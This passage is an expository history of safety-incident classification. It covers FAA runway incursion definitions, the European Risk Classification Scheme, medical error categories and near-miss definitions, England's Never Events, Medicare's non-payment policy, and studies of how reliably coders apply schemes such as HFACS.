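Before October 2007, the FAA classified a mower straying onto an empty runway as a "surface incident", because there was no aircraft for the mower to hit. That month, at the start of its 2008 fiscal year, the FAA adopted ICAO's definition of a runway incursion, which includes such cases. The trade publication AIN (2007) reported that countries had used at least 20 definitions of the term before ICAO adopted a common one in 2005.

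The FAA grades incursions from A to D. In grade A, people narrowly avoid a collision. In grade B, there is a significant chance of a collision and someone may have to react quickly. In grade C, there is ample time or distance to avoid one. The new grade D covers events with no immediate consequence for safety, such as the mower's. The old grades C and D both became grade C, while A and B stayed the same.

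*Runway Safety* (Krakowski, 2008), a statement to Congress on the FAA's behalf, gave counts under both definitions. The full-year figures for 2008 and 2009 come from the FAA's *Runway Safety Report 2010* (2010).

| Fiscal year | Old definition | New definition | Grades A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 330 | – | 31 |
| 2007 | 370 | 891 | 24 |
| 2008 | 388 by mid-September | 1,009 | 25 |
| 2009 | – | 951 | 12 |

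Runway incursions rose by 13% from 2007 to 2008 when both years are counted under the new definition. The originally published counts nearly tripled, from 370 to 1,009, mostly because only the 2008 count used that definition. The FAA recounted 2007 and explained the change to Congress, which avoided the worst of the confusion.

The new definition also changed who seemed to be at fault. In 2008 the FAA attributed about 65% of incursions to pilots, 25% to drivers and pedestrians, and 10% to air traffic controllers. Krakowski acknowledged that the controllers' share had dropped because the new definition added many pilot and driver mistakes that hadn't brought aircraft too close together. An official who used the percentages to divide a training budget would have moved money away from controllers, even if they were making as many mistakes as before.

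The FAA preferred to judge its progress by grade A and B incursions, which had fallen from 53 in 2001 to 24 in 2007. That was sensible because the definition of those grades had not changed, but the numbers were now too small to show much from one year to the next. In September 2008, when the count stood at 23, Krakowski told Congress that the agency was on track to match or slightly improve on its best year. The final count was 25. GAO (2008) pointed out at the same hearing that the rate per million takeoffs and landings had already risen, because there were fewer flights. In 2009 the total number of incursions fell by 6%, but traffic fell by more, so the rate rose from 17.2 to 18.0 per million operations. Serious incursions fell by about half that year, even after allowing for traffic.

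It is hard to trace any rule to the new definition. In 2008 the FAA began requiring controllers to give explicit taxi instructions and barred them from clearing an aircraft for takeoff until it had crossed every runway on its route, but both changes followed NTSB recommendations. The main benefit of the wider definition was that it provided more minor events to study, though it also caused a break in the records.

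### Scoring an event in Europe

In European law, Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, mechanics and others to report certain events, and limits the use of those reports against them. Regulation 2015/1018 lists the events. *Easy Access Rules for Occurrence Reporting* (2022), a guide from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, shows the list's five annexes: flying, technical faults and maintenance, air navigation services, airports and ground services, and simpler aircraft such as gliders and balloons. People can report anything else voluntarily. Because the events are listed, reporters have less need to judge how close one came to disaster.

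Officials make that judgement afterwards, using the European Risk Classification Scheme. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) requires them to score the worst likely accident an event could have led to, and how close it came to that accident, regardless of the actual outcome.

Suppose a jet with 150 passengers descends towards a hill in cloud. The terrain warning sounds, and the crew climb away. The likely accident is a collision with terrain, which could kill more than 100 people, so officials give the incident the highest severity grade, X. They then work through eight barriers in order, counting the one that stopped the accident and any that remained after it, but none that came before.

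| Barrier | Weight | Points in this event |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design and maintenance | 5 | 0, comes before the warning |
| 2. Planning | 2 | 0, comes before the warning |
| 3. Rules and procedures | 3 | 0, comes before the warning |
| 4. Awareness of the danger | 2 | 0, comes before the warning |
| 5. Warning systems and the response to them | 3 | 3, stopped the accident |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 | 1, assumed to remain |
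| 7. Protections, including luck | 1 | 1, assumed to remain |
| 8. Low energy | 1 | 0, does not apply to terrain |

The points add up to 5, which the regulation converts to a barrier score of 3. The event is therefore an X3, which is yellow ("elevated risk") and has a numerical value of 1,000.

The result depends heavily on the last point. The regulation's seventh barrier includes "providence", and an official could reasonably decide that luck would not have saved a jet about to hit a hill. The total would then be 4 and the barrier score 2, making the event an X2, which is coded red for "high risk" and has a value of 10,000. If the warning had failed and the crew had seen the hill at the last moment, the event would be an X1, with a value of 100,000.

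The values let analysts add up events of different kinds, but a few high scores can dominate the total, since one X1 counts as much as 100 X3s. The European regulation fixes the same weights for every aircraft and airport, whereas the NRC uses a separate model for each plant. Fixed weights make scoring much quicker, but the numbers are better for sorting events than for estimating the chance of a crash.

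The category officials choose for the likely accident also limits the score. They can grade an incident X if a large jet nearly hits another on the runway, but no higher than S if it nearly runs off the end, however many people are on board. An S scores half as much as an X.

### From scores to European rules

National authorities have had to use the scheme since January 2023. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021), they check the risk rating in each report and correct it if necessary before the report goes into a shared European database. They can convert ratings from certain older systems, using the occurrence category and the size of the aircraft to work out the severity, so a wrong category can produce a wrong risk score.

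A red score may call for quick action on a single event. *European Risk Classification Sheme* (Pelchen-Medwed, 2023) suggests that it can also help investigators find serious incidents among many reports. For slower problems, EASA combines the scores to compare types of accident in its annual safety review. The results inform the European Plan for Aviation Safety, which lists what the agency and governments intend to do about each major risk. If a new rule is needed, the plan includes a rulemaking task, under which EASA consults the industry and drafts a text, often for the Commission to adopt.

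Europe's requirement for upset training came from such a task. The Commission adopted the requirement in 2018, more than four years before authorities had to use the scoring scheme, so the scores cannot explain it. Governments did not have to report on how they were using the scheme until March 2026. EASA does not have to write a rule in response to a high score and can choose training, research or publicity instead.

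## 1999–2026: Medical errors, near misses and lists of events that should never happen

The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), first released in November 1999, estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 patients a year in American hospitals. It described NASA's reporting system for pilots as the most sophisticated of its kind and proposed that medicine also collect reports of near misses.

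The Institute wanted two reporting systems. Hospitals would have to tell their state about errors that killed or seriously harmed a patient, and the public would see the findings. Staff could report errors that did little or no harm voluntarily and in confidence. The Institute thought it would be hard to both hold hospitals to account and encourage people to admit mistakes through a single system. But the split meant that a hospital's legal duty to report an error depended on how much harm it had done rather than how much it could have done.

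At least a third of the states already had some form of mandatory reporting, but the number of reports varied widely. Colorado's programme received 17 reports in its first two years, while New York's received about 20,000 a year. Nursing homes sent in 14,000 of the nearly 15,000 reports that Connecticut received in 1996. Few states combined their reports to look for patterns. The Institute therefore asked Congress to put a new body, soon known as the National Quality Forum (NQF), in charge of a standard taxonomy. Congress never created a national mandatory reporting system, but in 2005 it gave legal protection to reports that hospitals voluntarily send to approved safety organizations.

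In its 2004 chapter on near misses, the Institute of Medicine wrote that near misses show how people keep errors from harming patients, as well as how things go wrong. For example, a patient might refuse the wrong pill because it looks different from yesterday's, preventing an error that the official safeguards missed. The Institute wanted analysts to code these recoveries. It also wanted them to use the same causal codes for near misses and harmful events, so that researchers could test whether the two had the same causes. It generally preferred to act on patterns in large databases, but thought one report could justify immediate action if it revealed something like a design fault in a device or a new side effect of a drug.

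### One overdose at three levels

The best-known American scale for drug errors is older than either report. The National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), a group of health organizations, created it in 1996. The current version has nine categories (NCC MERP, 2022).

| Category | What happened |
|---|---|
| A | Circumstances could have caused an error |
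| B | An error did not reach the patient |
| C | It reached the patient but did no harm |
| D | The patient needed monitoring to confirm there was no harm, or treatment to prevent it |
| E | Temporary harm that needed treatment |
| F | Temporary harm that led to a hospital stay or a longer one |
| G | Permanent harm |
| H | The patient needed treatment to stay alive |
| I | Death |

Suppose a nurse misreads a prescription for 10 units of insulin and draws up 100. If a colleague notices before the injection, the error is category B. If the patient gets the dose but staff realize at once, give sugar, check the patient's blood all night and find no harm, it is category D. If the patient's blood sugar drops so far that doctors have to put in a breathing tube, it is category H. The nurse made the same mistake each time, and the same remedy, such as a syringe that holds less insulin, might prevent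 all three.

The letter can also depend on how well the hospital responds. If nobody had noticed the overdose until the next day and the patient had come to no harm, the error would have been rated C, so the more careful ward gets the worse letter. The letters also don't rise steadily with lasting harm. An error that stops a patient's heart is rated H even if the patient recovers completely, while one that permanently damages the kidneys is rated G. A hospital's average letter would therefore be a poor measure of its safety, even if its coders always agreed.

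Until 2022 the official diagram of the index coloured deaths green and the "no error" category red. NCC MERP then changed deaths to red so that the colours better matched the severity of the outcome.

### The WHO framework

The World Health Organization set out to give every country the same vocabulary. Its drafting group spent three years on the *Conceptual Framework for the International Classification for Patient Safety* (2009), which sorts information about an incident into ten classes and defines 48 concepts. The classes include the type of incident, the outcome for the patient, contributing factors, and how someone detected the problem. WHO described it as a framework to which national schemes could relate, but "not yet a complete classification".

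Unlike the NCC MERP index, the framework records the kind of event separately from the harm, which it grades as none, mild, moderate, severe or death. The two are hard to separate in practice, as one of WHO's examples shows. A patient taking warfarin, a drug that thins the blood, slips on the way to the bathroom at night. If the patient is unhurt, the incident type is a fall. If staff find the patient unconscious on the floor the next morning, the type would probably be "clinical management", and the fall would become a contributing factor. An analyst who counted only the incidents coded as falls would miss some of the worst falls. The framework lets coders give an incident more than one type, which would prevent this if they always did so.

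### When is it a near miss?

WHO calls an event a near miss only if it did not reach the patient. The Institute of Medicine's 2004 definition covers any act or omission that could have harmed a patient but did not, because of luck, prevention or a timely response. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) also requires that the event did not reach the patient, but it uses "incident" differently from WHO. AHRQ's definition appears in *Data extraction table with findings from individual studies*, a supplement to an international review of reporting systems. Three mistakes with a blood transfusion, based on WHO's examples, show how these differences affect classification.

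| Event | WHO | AHRQ | Institute of Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse connects the wrong patient's blood but notices before it starts to flow | Near miss | Near miss | Near miss |
| The blood goes in but happens to be compatible | No-harm incident | Incident | Near miss |
| The blood is incompatible and the patient dies | Harmful incident | Incident | Adverse event |

WHO uses "incident" for near misses, events that reach the patient without causing harm, and events that cause harm. AHRQ uses it only for the last two. Denmark's patient safety law of 2003 counts near misses as "adverse events", a term that most other schemes reserve for actual harm. A comparison of adverse events in Danish and American hospitals would therefore make Danish hospitals look more dangerous, because their count includes near misses.

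*Near Misses as Signals of System Vulnerability in Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, uses a still wider definition, which includes dangerous events that staff interrupt before they cause permanent injury. If a patient struggles to breathe after a lung operation and then recovers, the event could be a near miss under this definition and a case of harm under WHO's.

Ward staff often use narrower definitions. A nurse interviewed for *Fix and forget or fix and report* described picking up the wrong bag of fluid, noticing, and putting it back. The nurse had been told to report such events, but said "we would drown in paperwork" if everyone did. Another interviewee said colleagues did not count an error as a near miss if they had a chance to fix it, which would exclude most of what WHO means by the term. *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital* found that most nurses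 in a Chinese hospital could not tell near misses from adverse events and hazards.

Disagreement over what counts as a near miss has lasted as long as the reporting systems. *Reporting and preventing medical mishaps* (2000) listed several competing definitions, and Woodier, Burnett and Sampson (2024), in *Updating Eindhoven*, still found no clear agreement among health staff, regulators and people from other industries. The recent *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* proposes recording separately whether an event reached the patient and how bad it could have been. This seems more useful than another definition, because analysts could then draw the line between near misses and other events wherever they needed.

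### From a list to a payment rule

In 2002 the NQF published a list of 27 "serious reportable events", such as surgery on the wrong body part or the discharge of a baby to the wrong person. It chose events that were serious, easy to identify and largely preventable. Apart from a few items such as wrong-site surgery, events counted only if they involved death or serious disability, so the insulin overdose would not count at levels B or D.

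In 2003, Minnesota became the first state to turn the NQF's list into law. Hospitals there must report each listed event, look for its causes and send the state a plan to prevent a repeat. The health department publishes the results under each hospital's name. By 2009, 27 American jurisdictions had reporting systems, and many used the NQF's list, which grew to 29 events in 2011.

At first a fall counted only if the patient died. Minnesota later added falls that caused serious disability, along with more kinds of pressure sore, and its yearly total more than doubled. As with runway incursions, most of the increase came from the new definition.

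Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, went further and refused to pay extra for some events, as Congress had ordered in the Deficit Reduction Act of 2005. The policy began in October 2008 and targeted conditions that were "reasonably" preventable (Wald, Richard and colleagues, 2012, *Chief nursing officers’ perspectives on Medicare’s hospital-acquired conditions non-payment policy*).

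Medicare pays hospitals a fixed price for each type of stay, and a complication can raise the price. Under the new policy, hospitals had to mark on the bill whether the patient already had the condition on arrival. If the patient did not, Medicare set the price as though the complication had not occurred. For example, Medicare might pay $10,000 for a stay, or $14,000 with a serious complication. A hospital whose patient caught an infection from a catheter, and had no other complication, would get $10,000. If the patient also had heart failure that raised the price anyway, the hospital would still get $14,000.

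Medicare's first conditions included three from the NQF's list: objects left inside patients, air bubbles in the bloodstream and transfusions of incompatible blood. But Congress had asked for conditions that were common or expensive and that showed up in billing codes, so Medicare added catheter infections, which the NQF had not listed. The NQF's list probably helped to establish that some events were a hospital's own fault, but Medicare could penalise only those it could identify through the billing system.

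### Did infections fall?

Lee, Kleinman and colleagues (2012) ran the strongest test of the policy in *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals*, which examined two of the added conditions, bloodstream infections from central catheters and urinary infections from bladder catheters. They used data from 398 hospitals or health systems for January 2006 to March 2011 to check whether infection rates changed after the policy by more than the earlier trend predicted. For comparison, they did the same for pneumonia in patients on ventilators, which the policy did not cover.

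| Infection | Covered by the policy? | Rate after the policy relative to before, allowing for the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Bloodstream, from central catheters | Yes | 1.00 |
| Urinary, from bladder catheters | Yes | 1.03 |
| Pneumonia, from ventilators | No | 0.99 |

None of the changes was statistically significant. All three infections had been declining well before October 2008, so a simple comparison of 2007 with 2010 would have made the policy look successful. The results were similar in large and small hospitals, and in those with many or few Medicare patients. The study does not cover falls or objects left in patients, and it could have missed improvements that hospitals made early because they knew the policy was coming.

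The penalty may have been too small. *Does pay for performance in HAI pay off?* (2012), a post on a blog about hospital infections, cites an estimate that the penalty would cost all American hospitals together about $1.1 million a year for six conditions, or a few hundred dollars per hospital.

Hospitals could also avoid the penalty through the codes on their bills. Jennifer Meddings and colleagues found that Michigan hospitals coded only 2.6% of hospital-acquired urinary infections as catheter infections in 2009, although catheters cause most of them. The policy reduced payment for 25 of 781,343 stays. The label had been just as rare before the policy, so this looks more like poor coding than deliberate evasion. But in a 2015 study of Medicare bills, Kawai and colleagues found that billing for both kinds of catheter infection dropped as soon as the policy began, and they thought new coding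 habits were the most likely reason. A regulator who relied on the bills would have concluded that patients were safer, but Lee and colleagues had found no such drop in infection surveillance data.

Changes to the surveillance definitions can cause similar confusion. *Association Between Federal Value-Based Incentive Programs and Health Care–Associated Infection Rates* examined later federal penalties and had to model revisions of the definitions separately from the penalties. It found no significant difference between hospitals that serve many poor patients and other hospitals in how their infection rates changed, but some of its estimates were very imprecise.

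### Potassium chloride

One of the clearest successes of medical reporting came from reviewing only ten deaths, without calculating any rates. Since 1996 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has required them to analyse the causes of "sentinel events", mainly unexpected deaths and serious injuries. In the first two years, it reviewed ten deaths from potassium chloride, a salt that patients often need in dilute form but that can stop the heart if injected undiluted. In eight of these cases, staff had injected the concentrate directly, usually because they mistook it for a drug in similar packaging.

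In February 1998 the Joint Commission advised hospitals to remove concentrated potassium chloride from wards so that nurses could not mistake it for another drug. England's patient safety agency warned of the same hazard in its first alert, in 2002. In 2003 the Commission made removal one of its safety goals for accredited hospitals.

Ten deaths could not show how common the mistake was, and under a heading like "medication error" they would have been lost among thousands of harmless errors. The accounts were still enough to act on because they described the same mistake, which was often fatal and cheap to prevent. NASA's early bulletins about altitudes near Las Vegas had worked in much the same way.

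England still lists mistakenly selecting strong potassium as an event that should never happen, and provisional figures show that its hospitals reported no cases in the year to March 2026. This is consistent with the rule having worked but cannot prove it, because nobody had a reliable count from before the change.

### Too many reports?

England built a much larger system than the Joint Commission's. From 2003 the National Reporting and Learning System collected reports from across the National Health Service (NHS) in England and Wales. It accepted any unintended or unexpected incident that harmed a patient or could have. *The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015) gives a total of 1.7 million reports, about a fifth of them falls.

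Macrae, a psychologist who had studied airline safety, argued that hospitals had mostly copied aviation's collection of incident reports without its system for acting on them. In Macrae's words, "we collect too much and do too little". Advocates of medical reporting often used the example of a defective orange wire in one aircraft, which could lead airlines everywhere to check the same wire in their own. That works because aviation has investigators who find out what is wrong and people whose job is to fix it.

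Repeated reports of the same problem suggest that nobody is learning from them, yet hospitals treat a rising number of reports as a sign of a good safety culture. A falling number may mean that staff have got used to the problem. More elaborate taxonomies cannot help much, because most reports contain little information and asking for more puts people off reporting. Macrae would use simple categories to find related events and investigations to explain them. Common falls could be counted another way, so that reports could focus on serious or surprising events.

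*Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply by Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens, agreed that more reports should not be the goal. But their group had analysed over 50,000 written accounts from general practice and other primary care, and thought that health services could still learn useful lessons from them, especially by asking for reports on particular subjects. Macrae's *Author response* (2015) accepted that such analysis can reveal the causes of common events and help set priorities, but maintained that in many places collecting data still distracted people from making improvements. *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) argued instead that reporting systems should concentrate on helping local staff to learn.

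Carson-Stevens and colleagues analyzed 42,729 reports from general practice, using a scheme based on WHO's framework to find the most frequent and most harmful types of incident. More than half of the reports came from just 30 organizations. Only a third mentioned any contributing factor, so the researchers could classify the events but could not identify causes that reporters had left out.

Billings, who had helped to set up NASA's system, had already made a similar complaint to Macrae's. An earlier editorial, *Incident reporting and patient safety*, quoted his warning that too many people thought reporting was the main thing medicine needed.

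Later research casts some doubt on the model. Woodier, Burnett and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Healthcare-System Safety through Near Misses*, reviewed 83 papers and interviewed 28 people in aviation, railways and shipping. They found no clear evidence that work on near misses alone improves safety. It seemed more likely to help as part of a wider system for managing risks, which most hospitals lacked. Even in transport, people found it easier to get changes made after serious harm than after a near miss. Evidence was lacking partly because companies seldom measured the results, so its absence does not show that work on near misses is useless.

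England has since moved some way towards Macrae's position. A national body to investigate serious risks to patients began work in 2017. A new service, Learn from Patient Safety Events, replaced the old reporting system, which closed in 2024. Under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, introduced in 2022, hospitals no longer have to investigate every event that crosses a threshold of harm, and can put more effort into those they expect to learn most from. This makes it easier to investigate a near miss thoroughly, but it also gives hospitals more discretion over what not to investigate.

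### England's Never Events

The NHS also has a much shorter list, introduced in 2009. NHS England's *Never Events framework*, published in September 2025, defines Never Events as "wholly preventable" because national guidance already provides strong barriers against them. A strong barrier is one that reliably stops the event, such as a syringe connector that does not fit the wrong kind of line.

This test concerns prevention, not severity. Many Never Events do no serious lasting harm, although people often assume they are the worst things that happen in hospitals. Events on Australia's equivalent list must also be wholly preventable, but they must cause serious harm or death as well. An injection into the wrong knee that does no damage could therefore be on England's list but not Australia's.

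The definition has caused trouble because some of the barriers proved weak. NHS England's *Never Events policy and framework* records the revisions.

| Date | Change to the current list |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | NHS England publishes a revised list but suspends the item on undetected placement of a breathing tube in the gullet |
| May 2019 | Dental anaesthetic injections in the wrong place no longer count |
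| April 2021 | Removal of the wrong tooth no longer counts |

Dentists had pointed out that no barrier could prevent every wrong-tooth extraction, because patients have different numbers of teeth in different places, often as a result of earlier treatment. A dentist who takes out the wrong tooth must still report a patient safety incident. Removing these extractions from the list lowered the count of Never Events without preventing any mistakes. The definition excludes hazards that have no reliable barrier, even though they may be the ones that most need national attention.

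Hospitals reported 403 Never Events for April 2025 to March 2026, according to provisional figures in NHS England's *Never Events framework consultation 2024* (2026). The largest groups were 166 cases of "wrong site surgery" (surgery or another procedure in the wrong place or on the wrong patient), 121 objects left inside patients and 50 wrong implants. "Wrong site surgery" covers very different harms, including 68 injections or nerve blocks in the wrong place and one operation in which surgeons removed an organ or other structure they had planned to keep.

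Sky News' *Gloves left inside patients and accidental organ removal among 403 'never' mistakes* (2026) reports that the total was the same as the year before. Some of these events probably happen because the barrier against them is a checklist or a swab count, which depends on busy people doing it properly every time. If the events really were wholly preventable, hundreds a year would instead mean that hospitals were failing to use barriers they already had.

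NHS England surveyed views on the list in 2024 and received 854 responses. Only 8% of respondents thought the framework was effective, and 66% considered it unfit for purpose. Many said that the name encouraged blame. The preferred option was a new system that would choose events for their importance to patients and the chance to learn from them, without requiring every event to be wholly preventable.

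In September 2025 NHS England began a "discovery phase" to test alternatives and hoped to finish it within six months. It still described the phase as under way in its report on events in April 2026, another edition of its *Never Events framework consultation 2024*. Until a replacement is ready, hospitals must keep reporting Never Events under the 2018 definition.

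## 2002–2026: Tests of how well incident categories work

Researchers usually test an incident scheme by having several people code the same events separately and comparing their labels. Few schemes for classifying causes have been tested this way as often as the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed from accidents in American naval aviation. It has 19 categories on four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions behind them, supervision, and the organization. If a tired pilot skips an item on a checklist, the slip belongs on the first level and the tiredness on the second. A roster that left too little time for rest belongs on the third, and the staffing cuts behind it on the fourth.

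In early tests, small groups of coders reached kappas of 0.65 to 0.95. Beaubien and Baker objected in 2002 that only the scheme's creators had tested it.

### Do coders agree?

Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 safety professionals to label 95 causes of real accidents just after a two-day HFACS course. On average, two coders chose the same level for 85% of the causes and the same category for 69%. On measures that, like kappa, correct for chance, agreement was 0.79 for levels and 0.67 for categories. Agreement on individual categories ranged from 0.82 for physical surroundings, such as bad weather, to 0.46 for decision errors.

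The task was easier than real coding because the coders did not have to decide what the causes were. Each cause was a single sentence that someone had already picked out of an accident record. The researchers had also rewritten statements that confused people in a trial run. Shappell and Wiegmann again co-wrote the paper.

In *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS*, Olsen (2011) found much lower agreement in Australian military air traffic control. Four controllers and three human factors specialists learned HFACS from a workbook and coded causes that Olsen had marked in 14 incident reports. In an earlier study, Olsen and Shorrock had tested the Australian military's version of HFACS, which adds finer codes beneath the categories. Four of their coders classified the same reports twice, 4 to 20 months apart, and matched their own earlier categories less than half the time.

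| Test | Coders | Agreement on broader labels | Agreement on finer labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ergai and colleagues | 125 safety professionals | 85% (4 levels) | 69% (19 categories) |
| Olsen | 4 controllers | 65% (levels) | 36% (categories) |
| Olsen | 3 specialists | 56% (levels) | 35% (categories) |
| Olsen and Shorrock | 11 controllers | 40% (categories) | 20% (finer codes) |

The tests used different material, so the rows are hard to compare, but coders always agreed more on the broader labels. This is partly because merging two categories removes every disagreement between them and cannot create a new one. However, rule-makers learn little more from "unsafe act" than they did from "pilot error" before Fitts and Jones divided it into narrower categories.

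Critics had called HFACS too coarse to suggest remedies, so in 2005 the US Department of Defense adopted a more detailed version with 147 codes, such as "checklist error". In *A Preliminary Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the U.S. Department of Defense*, O'Connor (2008) had 123 naval aviators each use this version on one of two real accidents. At least half of the aviators selected the same code in 17 cases, but none of those codes reached O'Connor's threshold for reliable agreement.

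That threshold of 0.6 was strict. For a yes-or-no choice, O'Connor's measure is roughly (1 − 2p)², where p is the share of coders who select a code. The score is 0 if they split evenly and 1 if they all agree, and reaching 0.6 requires about 89% of them to select the code. "Command oversight inadequate" narrowly missed the threshold because 88% selected it.

But the aviators also did poorly against a reference list that two psychologists had drawn up. For one accident, they matched only six of the 21 codes on the list more often than chance would predict. Some codes overlapped. The definition of "complacency", for example, mentioned overconfidence, which had its own code. O'Connor thought that the department could drop at least a third of the codes, and that coders needed more than the two hours of practice these aviators had received.

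*Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell, 2015) reviewed 14 papers and concluded that most had found acceptable agreement, especially where coders had more training and used the original scheme. In a later *Letter to the Editor*, the reviewers described some of the reported levels as acceptable and others as not. These findings suggest that trained people can use HFACS consistently on causes that someone else has written out clearly. The evidence that busy staff can do so from raw reports is much weaker.

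Medicine has the same trade-off between detailed categories and agreement among raters. For *Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007), Forrey, Pedersen and Schneider had 101 people rate 27 scenarios on the nine-category NCC MERP index. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.61, and it rose to 0.74 when the researchers merged the nine categories into six.

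Combining records from different places can also remove detail. *Automated Triaging and Transfer Learning of Incident Learning Safety Reports* (2025) used reports from a radiotherapy department, which scored severity from 0 to 4, alongside an international database with grades from "minor" to "critical". Using them together required reducing both scales to "high" and "low", which put "potential serious" events in the same group as critical ones.

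The choice between two causal codes can decide who is blamed for a railway incident. When a British train driver passed a red signal, the cause could be coded as "misjudgement" or "disregard". Railway inspectors described a driver who seemed to have made every effort to brake in poor weather, but the case was still coded as "disregard". That code suggests disciplining the driver, while "misjudgement" would be more likely to prompt a check of the track or the signal's position.

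### Workers who classify their own reports

In many workplaces, the person who reports a hazard also chooses its category. In *The Effectiveness of Safety Observation Classification*, Pulkkinen, Lindholm and Nenonen (2026) checked 1,988 observations that workers at a scaffolding company had sorted into nine categories. For each category, they measured recall, the share of the observations belonging there that workers had put there, and precision, the share of the observations workers had put there that belonged. Both measures varied between categories.

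| Category | Share of observations | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery, equipment, scaffolding, tools | 29.0% | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| Risk-taking | 18.3% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Passageways, exit routes | 12.9% | 94.1% | 98.3% |
| Weather conditions | 3.5% | 62.3% | 87.8% |
| Noise, lighting, temperature | 1.7% | 72.7% | 64.9% |
| Chemicals, air purity | 1.3% | 84.6% | 64.7% |

Workers did well with most of the common categories and worse with the rare ones. Judging by the percentages, about 69 observations concerned the weather, but workers gave only 49 that label, six of them wrongly. A manager using the labels to decide whether to buy grit for icy yards would have underestimated the problem. Workers may have made somewhat more mistakes than the figures show, because the researchers corrected the workers' labels instead of coding the reports afresh, and people tend to leave a plausible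 label alone.

The company then revised its list. It gave scaffolding its own category, added "Other", and dropped the separate categories for weather, noise and chemicals, most of which would now presumably fall under "Working conditions". Workers will probably use the new list more consistently, but finding out how often they breathe in solvent will require reading the reports.

### Looking for the expected causes

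Coders can agree perfectly and still miss the cause that matters if nobody looked for it. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) made this argument in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, based on eight Swedish manuals for accident investigators. Any manual rests on assumptions about how accidents happen. These guide which facts investigators collect, and therefore which causes they report and what they recommend. In all eight manuals, accidents were the result of chains of cause and effect, often several at once. Investigators trained this way may have little to record if an accident arose from ordinary activities interfering with each other, without any clear failure.

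Manuals describe what investigators are supposed to do, which may differ from what they do. The same researchers later interviewed 22 Swedish investigators and found that in many inquiries, investigators stopped looking once they found a cause with an available remedy. This supports the general argument but suggests that practical limits matter as well as the theory in the manual.

From January 1990 to February 1999, the US railroad regulator's database attributed only 18 accidents to operators falling asleep. The NTSB doubted this figure because people fall asleep so often in other kinds of transport. It had blamed fatigue for two accidents that the database listed as failures to comply with signals. Both descriptions could be true, but only a finding of fatigue suggests a need for a rule on working hours. In Britain, the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash estimated that about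 85% of cases in which trains passed red signals had been classified as driver error. It told companies to stop presuming that the driver was the main cause.

Researchers can build the same limit into software. In *Improving Aviation Safety Analysis*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2025) trained a language model to apply HFACS to private flying, but used only the two lower levels because accidents in private flying rarely involve organizational factors. Leaving out the upper levels is reasonable when the pilot owns the plane. But a regulator who used the model to classify flying-school accidents would not learn from it that a school had overworked its instructors, because the model has no code for that.

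People may keep using categories that fit badly because other things have come to depend on them. In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that classifications become infrastructure in this way, and that people rarely notice them while they work. One of their main cases is the international classification of diseases, which by their account began with about 200 categories because Austrian census forms had that many lines. Doctors, insurers and governments later built their own systems around it. Medicare's penalties for hospital infections, for example, relied on billing codes from an American version.

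Forms, software, training courses and annual targets come to depend on an incident scheme's categories. Changing a category means changing all of these, and possibly relabelling hundreds of thousands of old reports. People still question categories, though. Dentists persuaded NHS England to stop counting wrong-tooth extractions as Never Events, and the international aviation team revises its list every few years. In both cases, someone was responsible for receiving complaints about the categories.

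### When a near miss looks like a success

Even a correctly labelled near miss can make people less careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and people in the space industry to judge a fictional manager who had cut corners before launching an unmanned spacecraft. In one version, the mission went well. In another, a design flaw caused a problem, but the craft survived because the sun happened to be in the right place. In the third, the same flaw destroyed the mission. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the one whose mission had no problem, and higher than the one whose mission failed, although all three had made the same decisions.

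In another experiment, people decided whether to drive a Mars rover through a likely sandstorm that had a 40% chance of wrecking its wheels. Some were also told that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three-quarters of them chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others. Past survival is only weak evidence of safety, since a rover that faced a 40% risk each time would still survive three storms in a row about 22% of the time (0.6³). Dillon and Tinsley argue that the near misses made the danger feel smaller without changing people's estimate of the odds. NASA's managers may have reacted similarly to the shuttle's foam.

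In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin described past near misses with hurricanes and other hazards in different ways. People took more risk if the description made the event seem like a disaster that did not happen, and less if it made clear that a disaster had almost happened. These choices were mostly hypothetical, but Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) found a similar pattern in American airline records from 1990 to 2007. Airlines' safety improved after near misses with clear signs of danger, but not after those without them.

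The wording of a form may therefore matter as much as how accurately incidents are coded. The label "no harm" can lead readers to take an incident less seriously. Under Europe's aviation scheme, officials name the worst likely accident, which makes them think about what nearly happened.

### The case for stable codes

Despite this disagreement, regulators still need codes and cannot rely on stories alone. To tell whether medication errors rose last year, someone has to decide which narratives describe medication errors. Comparing two hospitals requires the same decision in both. Without a count, regulators are likely to write rules for the events that are best told or get the most television coverage. Dillon and Tinsley's experiments strengthen this argument by showing how much a reader's judgement can depend on how someone tells the story.

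Imperfect codes can still reveal a trend if the mistakes stay constant. If weather hazards at the scaffolding company doubled from 69 to 138 and workers still recognized 62% of them, the recorded count would rise from 49 to about 92. The manager would see an increase of 88% instead of 100%, which is close enough for most purposes. But a change in coding habits can look like a change in hazards. If training raised the share of hazards workers recognized to 90% and the number of hazards stayed at 69, the count would still rise by nearly 40%.

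Medicare's infection policy shows what stable codes are worth. Without separate surveillance data, the drop in billed infections might have passed for a success.

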